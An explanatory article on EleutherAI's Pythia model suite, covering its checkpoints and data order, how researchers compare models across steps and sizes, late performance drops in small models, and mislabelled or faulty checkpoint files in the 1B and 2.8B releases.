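# The Pythia model suite as a tool for studying training and memorization

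## Training checkpoints and who had access to them before 2023

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, released in 2023 to help researchers study how language models develop during training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, EleutherAI published 154 copies saved at successive points in training, along with the training text and its order. Researchers have since used the suite to work out which texts a model memorizes, how the training text affects factual recall and gender bias, and when particular internal mechanisms appear. In 2022, much of this work would have required a connection to a large company or the money to train a set of models from scratch.

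### How training works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give 44% to "all", 33% to "the" and 15% to "your". To generate text, software picks one continuation, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The software can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities or always take the most probable continuation. The second method, greedy decoding, gives the same output every time, which makes it convenient for experiments that other people need to repeat.

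The pieces of text are called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may be split into several. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that many later projects tried to match, has 175 billion parameters.

Training begins with random weights. Software runs the model over text from a large collection and compares its prediction at each position with the actual next token. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With the textbook's figures, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and −ln 0.15, or about 1.90, if it is "your". An algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change to reduce the loss, and a setting called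 the learning rate controls the size of the changes.

Training processes a collection of text in batches and updates the model's weights after each batch. Each update is a step, and one full pass through the collection is an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an epoch takes 20 steps with 1,000 examples and batches of 50. Pythia's runs were much larger, with about 2.1 million tokens per step and 143,000 steps in a full run. The learning rate usually changes during training. For the largest model in Meta's OPT family, it rose from zero over the first 2,000 steps and then declined to a tenth of its peak, according to *OPT* (2022).

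A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at a particular training step. Developers keep checkpoints partly so that a run that crashes can resume from the last one. Researchers can use a series of them to see how a model changes during training, for example by running the same test on the copies from steps 2,000 and 3,000.

*EvoLM* (2025) compared models that had completed a full training schedule on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general benchmarks and mathematics problems, probably because the longer run's learning rate had not yet come down. A checkpoint is therefore good evidence about its own run but weaker evidence about what a shorter run would have produced.

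The training described so far is pretraining, which produces base models such as the Pythia models. A base model continues text and does little else, so if it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, which typically starts with instructions paired with suitable responses, then moves on to human preferences and, in many recent systems, reasoning problems.

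### Why the finished model is not enough

With only a model's final weights, a researcher can test what the model does and, with effort, analyze how it does it. But every training step changes the same weights, and the final copy contains only their last values, so it doesn't show when an ability appeared or what the model did before that.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found a case of this in Pythia. It tested the models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible continuation is Mary. Finished Pythia models rank the right name higher almost every time. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model did so in only 32% of prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. The overall loss did not reveal this problem, falling steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

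The dip recurred in all nine further runs of that size that Dahiya and Blondin examined, which differed in their initial weights, data order or other random choices. They attribute it to components that copy the repeated name becoming active early, when the component that later suppresses it has barely started to develop. An analyst with only the finished model would have had little reason to suspect the dip or its cause.

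Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, made the general argument for studying models during training in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. She draws on evolutionary biology. A structure inside a trained network may be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone, and someone who looks only at the final model can easily invent a purpose for it. She nearly made a related mistake in one of her own projects. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) and found that the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. The clusters could have been separate endpoints, or one could have been made up of slower runs still moving toward the other. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly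 attached to it, though some others did move to the better one.

Saphra does not claim that every question about a model requires its training history. A researcher can establish from a finished model that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the text. Even with the training history, a researcher needs an experiment to prove what caused a change.

The need for experiments is most obvious when the question is which text taught a model something. Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital city of France is". Its training text may contain thousands of documents that mention both Paris and France, and the final weights do not reveal which of them mattered, or whether any single one did. Counting mentions helps up to a point, since models tend to do better on facts that come up often, but that is only a correlation. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*,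 set out what a direct test involves:

1. Choose a behaviour, and a stretch of training between two checkpoints.
2. Find the documents in that stretch that should matter if the hypothesis is right, such as those that mention both Paris and France.
3. Edit or replace those documents, resume training from the earlier checkpoint on the altered text, and compare the result with the original later checkpoint.

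If the two versions behave differently, the edit is the natural explanation because everything else stayed the same, though Nadkarni and colleagues note that it need not be the only cause of the behaviour. The method needs the checkpoints, the text, the exact order of the data, and the optimizer state, which is a set of running statistics that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights. Without the order, researchers cannot tell which documents the model was trained on between the two checkpoints.

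*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the question "which text caused this?" It can mean what would tend to happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, or how each example affected this particular model during the run that produced it. Answering the second question requires a record of that run. The paper also argues that such records are useful in practice, because a developer who sees a bias building up, or the model starting to memorize sensitive text, can still change the data, which may work better than patching the finished model.

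### What outsiders could get before Pythia

In 2022, several families of language models were available to download, some in a good range of sizes, but each lacked something that a controlled study of training needs. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared six commonly used families with their own.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Checkpoints per model | Main obstacle for studies of training |
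|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million, 1.5 billion | 1 | Finished models only |
| GPT-3 | 350 million, 175 billion (estimates) | 1 | Paid interface, no weights |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million, 20 billion | 30 | Data set-up, tokenizer and code differ between models |
| OPT | 125 million, 175 billion | 2 | Training text not public |
| T5 | 60 million, 11 billion | 1 | Finished models only |
| BLOOM | 560 million, 176 billion | 8 | Small undocumented differences in data order |
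| Pythia | 70 million, 12 billion | 154 | |

For each model family, the checkpoint column gives the count for the model with the fewest checkpoints. This rule is strict but sensible, because comparing models across sizes requires checkpoints at every size.

GPT-3 was the best known of these models and the least open. Outsiders could send text to OpenAI's servers and pay for the output, within the limits OpenAI placed on research. The models behind the interface were similar but not identical to those in OpenAI's published paper, and their sizes were known only from outside estimates.

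Meta released the OPT models without their training text. Fewer than ten intermediate checkpoints were public, and only for the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Batch size also varied with model size, from half a million to four million tokens. After 10,000 steps, one model had trained on 5 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, so two OPT models compared at the same step could have had very different amounts of training.

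BLOOM, a multilingual model family from the BigScience collaboration, came closer. Researchers could apply for access to its training text, although its maintainers warned that they might not keep all of it available indefinitely. When a BLOOM training run became unstable, the developers rewound it and skipped the sequences involved, but they did not record the resulting differences between models. Any two BLOOM models therefore saw almost the same text in almost the same order. That is close enough for most purposes, but studying the effect of one document at one training step requires an exact match.

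EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models had public training text and the most checkpoints of any earlier family. Biderman and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, the models are not a suite, because they differ in architecture, training code, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and the preparation and order of the data. Researchers used them as one anyway because they had nothing better. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-Neo in 2022 to study how memorization grows with model size, and repeatedly remarked on the lack of suitable models. If the 20-billion-parameter model memorizes more than a smaller one, the other differences between them make it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to size.

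The MultiBERTs and Stanford's Mistral models (no relation to the French company) were partial exceptions. Both offered checkpoints from several runs of the same model with different random seeds. They were built to measure how much a result depends on chance, not how it changes with scale.

The most informative studies of training in 2022 came from people with private access. For *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, all at Meta, trained their own models with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured how often each model's top prediction for the next token in its training text was correct. Larger models reached any given level of accuracy sooner. They also memorized more before overfitting, the point at which predictions on unseen text begin to get worse. The team did not release the models.

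*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) used checkpoints obtained directly from OPT's developers, for six model sizes up to 175 billion parameters. It found that models of different sizes make similar predictions once they reach the same perplexity, a measure derived from the average loss. Models of every size also went through a stage of assigning rising probability to sentences that were grammatical but made little factual sense. The larger models later reversed this trend, but the smallest did not. There is no particular reason to doubt either study, but most outsiders could not load the same checkpoints to verify the results or run follow-up experiments.

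### EleutherAI's three requirements

EleutherAI grew out of frustration with this kind of restricted access. According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and it became a non-profit institute in early 2023. The paper *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes its early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Before Pythia, they had produced the GPT-Neo models and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models.

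After their survey, Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for a suite that could support scientific work:

- **Public access.** Anyone can obtain both the models and the text used to train them. GPT-3 and OPT fail here.

- **A traceable training history.** Intermediate checkpoints are available, all models receive the data in the same order, and researchers can match each checkpoint to the exact text used up to that point. The developers also document the training procedure and its settings. BLOOM's skipped sequences fall short of this, and so do the changes in data order among the GPT-Neo models.

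- **Consistency across sizes.** The models span several orders of magnitude and share one set of design decisions, reasonably close to common practice for large models. A researcher can then put a difference between a small model and a large one down to size with some confidence.

In early 2023 Pythia was the only public suite that met all three requirements. Later open families such as OLMo and LLM360 also have public checkpoints, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examined them alongside Pythia. To meet the requirements, Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of each model's best performance. They also decided against training each model several times with different seeds, because doing that rigorously would have cost far more than they could afford.

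## How the Pythia suite was built and which comparisons it allows

Biderman and colleagues put consistency first, so they gave every Pythia model nearly the same training, whether or not it suited a model of that size. They trained each of eight sizes twice, once on the Pile (the standard models) and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents (the deduplicated models). Every run lasted 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, per step. Each run therefore used 299,892,736,000 tokens, the same amount that OpenAI and Meta had used for GPT-3 and OPT.

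### Sizes, data and cost

| Model | Parameters outside embeddings | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Training tokens per parameter | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.2 million | 6 | 128 | 0.001 | 21,300 | – |
| 31M | 4.7 million | 6 | 256 | 0.001 | 9,800 | – |
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 0.001 | 4,300 | 510 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | 1,850 | 1,030 |
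| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 740 | 2,540 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 296 | 4,830 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 212 | 7,120 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 108 | 14,240 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 44 | 33,500 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 25 | 72,300 |

Each model's name gives its total number of parameters. This total includes embedding parameters, which only turn tokens into lists of numbers at the input or turn such lists back into scores for tokens at the output. They make up 73% of the 70M model but only 4% of the 12B model, so Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without them (the second column) for most analyses. The 12B model is about 170 times as large as the 70M model by total parameters, and about 600 times as large without embeddings. Early papers use names that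 EleutherAI dropped in January 2023, such as 19M for the 70M model.

EleutherAI added the 14M and 31M models in November 2023 for alignment researchers who wanted small models for work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. According to the model card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the 14M model exists only in a deduplicated version. But the project's repository lists a standard version, and in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more standard runs of each of the five smallest sizes, including 14M, with different seeds.

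All Pythia models use a layer design that developers generally advise against below 6 billion parameters. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. In most models the feedforward part works on the result of attention, but in Pythia both parts work on the same input and the model adds their outputs, which makes training faster. Biderman and colleagues used this parallel arrangement throughout because it was becoming common in the largest models. They expected it to reduce the small models' performance, but those models did about as well on benchmarks as OPT models of the same size.

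The batch size was also unusually large for models under a billion parameters, at four to eight times the standard. This did not hurt convergence, and it let EleutherAI train the 70M model on 32 GPUs instead of the four that a GPT-3-style batch would have allowed. The 1B model is the one exception to the common recipe. EleutherAI trained the others in fp16, a 16-bit number format, but used bf16 for the 1B model because its loss spiked late in training with fp16 and did not recover.

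Training one set of eight models took 136,070 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours, more than half of them for the 12B model. The total was four times that, 544,280 GPU-hours, because EleutherAI trained a set on each of two datasets and then trained everything again. In the first release, now called version 0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for the 6.9B and 12B models, but only to a tenth of its peak for the others. Small inconsistencies like these had made GPT-Neo hard to use, so the team removed them and replaced the public models on March 31, 2023.

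The retraining made no difference to benchmark results, but it added checkpoints from the first thousand steps. The old models are still available under names ending in "v0", but EleutherAI relabelled the steps of the three large-batch models so that the same label always means the same number of tokens. The checkpoint labelled step 1,000 in the old 1.4B model was therefore saved at step 500.

### From a checkpoint to its text

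Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first is from step 0, before any training. The next ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are from every 1,000th step between 1,000 and 143,000. The early checkpoints are close together because models change fastest at the start.

Researchers find out what text a checkpoint has trained on by using the data loader, the software that feeds text to the model during training. EleutherAI shuffled the documents, joined them with a special token between them, and cut the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. The model predicts each token after the first from the ones before it, so 2,048 predictions need 2,049 tokens. A sequence can begin in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another.

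The published files contain these sequences in their final order, and Biderman and colleagues supply a script that prints the sequences used in any range of steps. Pietro Lesci, who co-wrote *PolyPythias*, has also repackaged the deduplicated data into 143 files, one for every 1,000 steps.

Converting between steps and text is simple multiplication:

- sequences used by step *s* = 1,024 × *s*
- tokens used by step *s* = 2,097,152 × *s*

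By step 40,000, for example, a model has trained on 40,960,000 sequences, or about 83.9 billion tokens. If an ability appears between the checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 41,000, the model trained on sequences 40,960,000 to 41,983,999 in that interval, counting from zero. Those sequences still contain 2.1 billion tokens, so the checkpoints only narrow the search.

The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, the deduplicated models began to repeat their text after about 98,700 steps. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models stopped a little short of one full pass.

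The boundary may be somewhat earlier than step 98,700. The published training settings reserve 3.1% of the text for validation and testing. If that split applied to the whole 207 billion tokens, the second pass began at about step 95,600. Anyone who needs a checkpoint safely within the first pass should probably use one from before step 95,000. Biderman and colleagues used step 93,000 for their before-and-after figures.

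### One model at different times

The simplest use of the suite is to compare two checkpoints of one model. Any difference between them almost certainly comes from the training in between, but it is easy to misjudge the role of the text in that training because the learning rate was also changing. After a short warm-up, the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. It was at about 84% of the peak at step 40,000, 55% halfway through training, and 30% around the start of the deduplicated models' second pass.

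The learning rate falls for most of training, so a text tends to change the weights less if it comes late. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) found that the learning rate considerably affected how strongly Pythia models memorized a batch of text. A model may therefore learn less from its last 10,000 steps than from an earlier 10,000 even if the later text was just as informative.

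As the *EvoLM* comparison showed, a mid-run checkpoint is also a poor substitute for a finished model with a smaller training budget. If the 1.4B model first completes some fact correctly at step 40,000, then this model has learned the fact after 84 billion tokens. But a 1.4B model may not need that many tokens to learn it, since a run planned for 60 billion would have lowered its learning rate sooner and might have learned the fact within that budget.

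Comparing nearby checkpoints avoids most of this trouble. Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing deduplicated models shortly before and after the second pass begins to see what repetition does. The learning rate barely changes over a few thousand steps, and the standard model at the same steps can serve as a control because it is still on its first pass through its text.

### Several sizes at the same step

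Comparing Pythia models of different sizes at the same step does not isolate the effect of size, because the learning rate also changes. Within each of the two sets, the models share their training text, its order, the batch size and the number of steps, but the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 12B model. Lowering the rate for larger models is normal practice, since a rate that suits a small model can destabilize a large one.

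*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) gives some idea of how much this could matter. It roughly measures how much training a run amounts to by multiplying the number of steps by the peak learning rate and by the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Among five Pythia models trained for the same number of steps, the product ranged from 1.43 down to 0.17 for the 6.9B model.

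A statistic describing the spread of weights in the attention layers mostly rose as the learning rate fell, from 1.05 at the highest rates to 1.18 at the lowest. However, the 410M and 1B models differed by 0.03 despite having the same learning rate, and the 6.9B model matched the 1B model when its lower learning rate should have put it above. Learning rate evidently doesn't explain all of the variation, but its effect can't be separated from that of size in these five models, because learning rate falls as size grows.

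Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing models that share a learning rate: 6.9B with 12B, 410M with 1B, or the three smallest with one another. The 410M and 1B models are the least closely matched, because the 1B model has fewer layers and used a different number format.

The amount of training relative to model size is harder to control for. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The 12B model was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, which is close to that, but the 70M model was trained on about 4,300, more than 200 times the recommended amount. A difference between the two at the final step could therefore come from the 70M model's small size or from its training far beyond the recommended amount.

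A researcher could match models by tokens per parameter instead of by step. The 1.4B model reaches 25 tokens per parameter at about step 17,000, so that checkpoint could be compared with the finished 12B model. But its learning rate is then still at 97% of its peak, while the 12B model's has fallen to its minimum. The 70M model passes the same ratio before step 1,000, when it can do very little. Researchers could also match models by loss, much as Xia and colleagues did with OPT, but the models will then have trained on different amounts of text. No method of matching controls for everything, so a claim about size is much safer if it holds under at least two methods.

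*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) shows why it is difficult to attribute differences between Pythia models to size alone. The paper measures how closely each layer's activity at a checkpoint resembles its activity in the finished model, on a scale where 1 means the two match. After 20% of training, the 2.8B model averaged 0.8 for its feedforward parts and 0.7 for attention, against roughly 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. The small models settled more slowly, but their peak learning rates were also about four to six times as high as the 2.8B model's, which by itself would keep their weights changing for longer.

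Diehl Martinez and colleagues link the slower settling to the number of dimensions that each layer effectively uses, but say that this is only a correlation. Similarly, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) report in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that large models trained with different seeds, unlike small ones, grow more alike again late in training.

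### An original run and a retrained one

In a retraining intervention, researchers resume training from a checkpoint but edit the text the model sees from then on. Biderman and colleagues used this method to test gender bias. They took some of the models trained on deduplicated data, went back to about 10,000 steps before the end of training, and resumed with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Comparing the resulting models with the originals assumes that resuming on unedited text would have reproduced the originals.

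In practice, repeating Pythia's training did not reproduce the published weights exactly. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt that started from the published step-0 weights and used the original settings and software but fewer GPUs. For the 70M deduplicated model, the similarity between the new weights and the published ones was 0.9999 at step 128, 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The likely reason is rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, and changing the number of GPUs changes how the additions are grouped. Of all the factors tested, this grouping had the largest effect.

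The same experiment included a run on the wrong data, the standard Pile. At step 1,000, its weights had a similarity of 0.922 to the published ones. Swapping the dataset therefore added only a little to the drift from the published weights that occurred even with the right data. Anyone who compares an edited run only with EleutherAI's published checkpoint could easily mistake this drift for an effect of the edit.

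This shouldn't be too alarming, because the first thousand steps from random weights are probably the worst case, and most interventions start much later, when the learning rate is low. Models with very different weights can also behave similarly. When Dahiya and Blondin trained a 160M model from a different seed, released as *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026), its loss on unseen text stayed within 0.056 of the original's from step 2,000 onward. However, models with similar average loss can still differ in many individual answers.

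The remedy is to resume training a second time, from the same checkpoint and on the same machines, but with the original text. Researchers can then compare the edited run with this control as well as with the published model. Repeating both runs a few times would be better, if the budget allows.

In the last 10,000 steps, the learning rate is only 10–11% of its peak, which limits both drift and the effect of an edit. An edit that has little effect that late might have had a much larger one if it had started at step 40,000.

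Resuming a training run also requires the optimizer state. For a long time EleutherAI posted this only for final checkpoints and asked researchers to email for the rest, because the files are large and it expected little demand. Its *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* page now includes optimizer states for all 154 checkpoints, although some files elsewhere in the suite are damaged.

When retraining is too expensive, the data order makes a cheaper estimate possible. Lesci and colleagues measure how much better a model predicts a batch of text at a later checkpoint than it did just before training on it. They then subtract the improvement over the same period on text that the model never trained on:

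effect of training = (change on the trained batch) − (change on unseen text)

The subtraction removes the improvement that would have happened anyway. This design, which economists call difference-in-differences, needs no new training run. It assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved equally on both sets of text. That assumption is reasonable for randomly shuffled data, at least on average over a batch, but the method is unreliable for a single document.

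### Late performance drops in small models

The small Pythia models also get worse toward the end of training, which affects any comparison at the final step. Biderman and colleagues' figures show this decline on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, each with a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points.

| Model | Standard, step 93,000 | Standard, final | Deduplicated, step 93,000 | Deduplicated, final |
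|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21.4 | 18.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 |
| 160M | 36.8 | 32.8 | 39.8 | 34.2 |
| 410M | 50.0 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| 1B | 54.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 58.0 |
| 12B | 68.4 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

Repeated text cannot be the main cause of the late drops, because the standard models' scores also fell and those models never began a second pass through the data. Van der Wal and colleagues found late drops across ten seeds in every size below 410M, so chance in a single run does not explain them either. The drops were largest in the smallest models. Scores did not fall on every test, however. The standard 70M model improved slightly over the same period on ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions.

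In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied the problem in detail, calling it "saturation". They found that the loss on a sample of the Pile rose late in training in models of up to 410 million parameters. For the 160M model, accuracy on SciQ, another science test, was 79.6% at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at the end. They also fitted a trend to the larger models and extended it to the smaller ones. The small models' final checkpoints were on average 8% worse than the trend predicted. Their best checkpoints were only about 4% worse, and some of that gap is expected because the learning rate had not finished falling at that point.

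Their explanation concerns the output layer, which turns a list of numbers into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. The length of that list is the model's width, which is 512 in the 70M model, so the scores can vary in only 512 independent ways. If the next-word patterns of real text require more than that, a narrow model cannot reproduce them all. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

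Godey and colleagues tested how few dimensions an output layer can have before performance suffers. They froze several larger models and trained new output layers for them with a restricted number of dimensions. Performance dropped noticeably below about 1,000 dimensions in every model they tested. The 70M and 160M Pythia models are below that width, and the 410M model is just above it.

This is good evidence that narrow models face a limit on how well they can perform, but weaker evidence about why they get worse after improving, since the output layer was just as narrow at step 1. Godey and colleagues report that the output layer used its dimensions more and more evenly until, around the time of the drop in performance, a few directions abruptly came to dominate. But this change might be a symptom of the drop, or both might have the same cause.

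Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained a 14M model that matched Pythia-14M except that its attention and feedforward parts worked in sequence instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rises near the end of training, and the number of dimensions its output layer effectively uses drops sharply. Neither happened in the matched model. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, used far fewer dimensions and still did not get worse.

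Neither a narrow output layer nor a gradual loss of dimensions is therefore enough to cause the late drop. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel arrangement. If they are right, the drop comes partly from applying a large-model design to small models. That seems the best explanation so far, but it rests mainly on one comparison at one very small size, and they leave the root cause to future work.

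The output layer may still help explain why narrow models do poorly. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) estimates that 95–99% of the training signal is lost on its way back through this layer, so the layer may slow learning as well as limit what a model can express. This would not explain why one 14M model declines and a nearly identical one does not.

Rounding error is another possible cause. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained small models on far more text than recommended. In some of them, the loss looked normal for most of the run, then rose permanently. These models' output scores had drifted to such large values that a 16-bit format could no longer accurately represent the differences between them. Lower precision in the output layer made the failure happen earlier, and 32-bit precision prevented it over the training lengths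 they tested.

The small Pythia models also trained for a very long time in 16-bit precision, but Chen and colleagues chose high learning rates to provoke the problem. They found in preliminary experiments that weight decay and larger batches, both of which Pythia used, delay it. The losses in their failed runs also kept climbing, whereas Godey and colleagues describe a drop in performance followed by a plateau. Resuming Pythia-70M from a mid-run checkpoint with a 32-bit output layer would test whether low precision contributed to the plateau, and would take fairly little compute.

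Until the cause is known, the fully trained 70M and 160M models should not be treated as typical of small language models. A trend across sizes at step 143,000 may look steeper than it should because the smallest models performed better earlier in training. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison at step 93,000 or by testing whether the trend holds without the models below 410M.

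## Gaps and errors in the released files

Repeating a comparison at step 93,000 only helps if the file labelled "step 93,000" contains the right model at that step. Since 2024, users have found several files that don't match their labels, and at 2.8B the errors are bad enough to spoil any comparison between the standard and deduplicated models. For most of the suite, there is no particular reason to doubt the labels. Some things that researchers need were never saved, and others became public only recently.

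### Missing checkpoints before step 2,000

The suite has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 (about 1 billion tokens) or between steps 1,000 and 2,000 (another 2.1 billion). Several abilities first appear in this period. A change that happens after 2.5 billion tokens falls at about step 1,190. A researcher who finds it absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000 can't tell whether it took 50 steps or 900, or which of two such changes came first. The learning rate also finishes its warm-up between those two checkpoints, at step 1,430, which could contribute to any difference between them.

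EleutherAI's training logs help a little because they record the loss between checkpoints. However, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) found in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that the public log for the 1B model starts at step 2,001 and that the 14M and 31M models have no public log. The official benchmark results are also sparser than the checkpoints, with 27 or 28 sets of results per model for the sizes from 70M to 1.4B.

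The other option is to train the model again and save it more often. Dahiya and Blondin did this for the 160M model because the released checkpoints were too far apart to show the shape of the dip they were studying. They saved a copy every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000 and found the dip's lowest point at step 2,850. Their 10,000-step run would take about 70 GPU-hours at EleutherAI's original speed, which many university groups could afford.

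A retrained model only approximates the original, though. At step 1,000, Dahiya and Blondin's model differed from the original by 0.287 in loss on unseen text, five times the largest gap they measured from step 2,000 onward. Their run also used a different seed, so researchers can't use it to identify which of the published training sequences came just before a change in the original model.

Resuming the original run from its step-1,000 checkpoint would keep the data order. Researchers could then check the new run against the published checkpoint at step 2,000, which it should nearly match. Those thousand steps would take about 7 GPU-hours for the 160M model and 500 for the 12B model, but resuming requires the optimizer state.

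### Which optimizer states are public

EleutherAI documents a full set of optimizer states only for the 1B model. An unsigned online note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports that the original training files for many other models now include them too, but with inconsistent naming and coverage. The files sampled for the note also contained the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. Anyone planning a retraining intervention should probably confirm that all three exist for the chosen checkpoint before designing the experiment.

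If the optimizer state is missing, a researcher can estimate it. Pythia's training algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the directions in which the loss would change) and one of their squares. These averages mostly reflect the last few dozen steps, so running the checkpoint over the batches that came just before it, without updating the weights, should give a fair approximation. It won't be exact, because the weights changed from batch to batch in the real run. Comparing the results with a control run that starts from the same estimate and uses the original text would cancel most of the error.

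### A wrong checkpoint in the 1B model

The 1B model is awkward to compare with the others because it uses a different number format. Its public log also consists of three runs joined by restarts. Wang and colleagues left it out of all their comparisons across sizes.

The standard 1B model's checkpoint for step 116,000 is wrong. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, as expected that late in training, but the weights at step 116,000 appear to come from a different run. It is the only 1B checkpoint that EleutherAI exported with different software, and it has been wrong since the first upload.

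A study that tests each checkpoint separately can easily skip one bad checkpoint out of 154. If left in, it would look on a graph like a sudden change that reverses 1,000 steps later, and someone looking for abrupt transitions could easily mistake it for a real one. A bad checkpoint affects more measurements in studies of how weights move. Wang and colleagues use the five preceding updates to predict the weights five checkpoints later, so at this setting the bad file affected 7 of their 123 measurement points, which they excluded.

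The original training files for the 1B model include a separate copy of step 116,000, which EleutherAI's conversion script could turn into a replacement. The copy may be unsound, but comparing its weights with those at steps 115,000 and 117,000 would quickly show whether it is.

### The 2.8B models

The most serious errors affect the 2.8B model, which EleutherAI has released five times under different names. William Li compared the weights in all five releases in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*. The names below refer to the standard versions.

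| Release | Standard files | Deduplicated files |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.7b | No fault found | No fault found |
| pythia-2.8b-v0 | Same weights as pythia-2.7b | Same weights as pythia-2.7b-deduped |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every step is a copy of version 0's final checkpoint | Same fault |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every step has the same weights, almost identical to the deduplicated model's final ones | No fault found |
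| pythia-2.8b | Two different faults, depending on the file format | No fault found |

The last row matters most, because pythia-2.8b is the version that most people download. Each of its checkpoints comes in several formats. The two single-file formats, model.safetensors and pytorch_model.bin, contain the same nearly final weights at every step. This error is easy to notice, because the model already seems almost fully trained at step 0. In the third format, which splits the weights across several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step. This error is harder to notice, because the files produce the normal learning curve of the deduplicated model.

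Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the same problem while checking files for a study of six Pythia sizes. Xun's appendix relies on Li for the history of the releases. It also cites a user's report from March 2026 that the files are identical from step 0 to step 6,300. However, the suite has no checkpoint at step 6,300, and Li found the fault in the single-file checkpoints at every step.

EleutherAI probably trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated version, though the model's files are intact. The first strong evidence came from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which introduced a test for whether one model derives from another. Models tend to predict text slightly better if they trained on it recently, so the test takes sequences from a known data order, measures how well the model predicts each one,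 and checks whether the results correlate with the sequences' positions. The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can detect it clearly with enough sequences. The model labelled 2.8b-deduped matched the order of the standard Pile so closely that the probability of such a match arising by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰.

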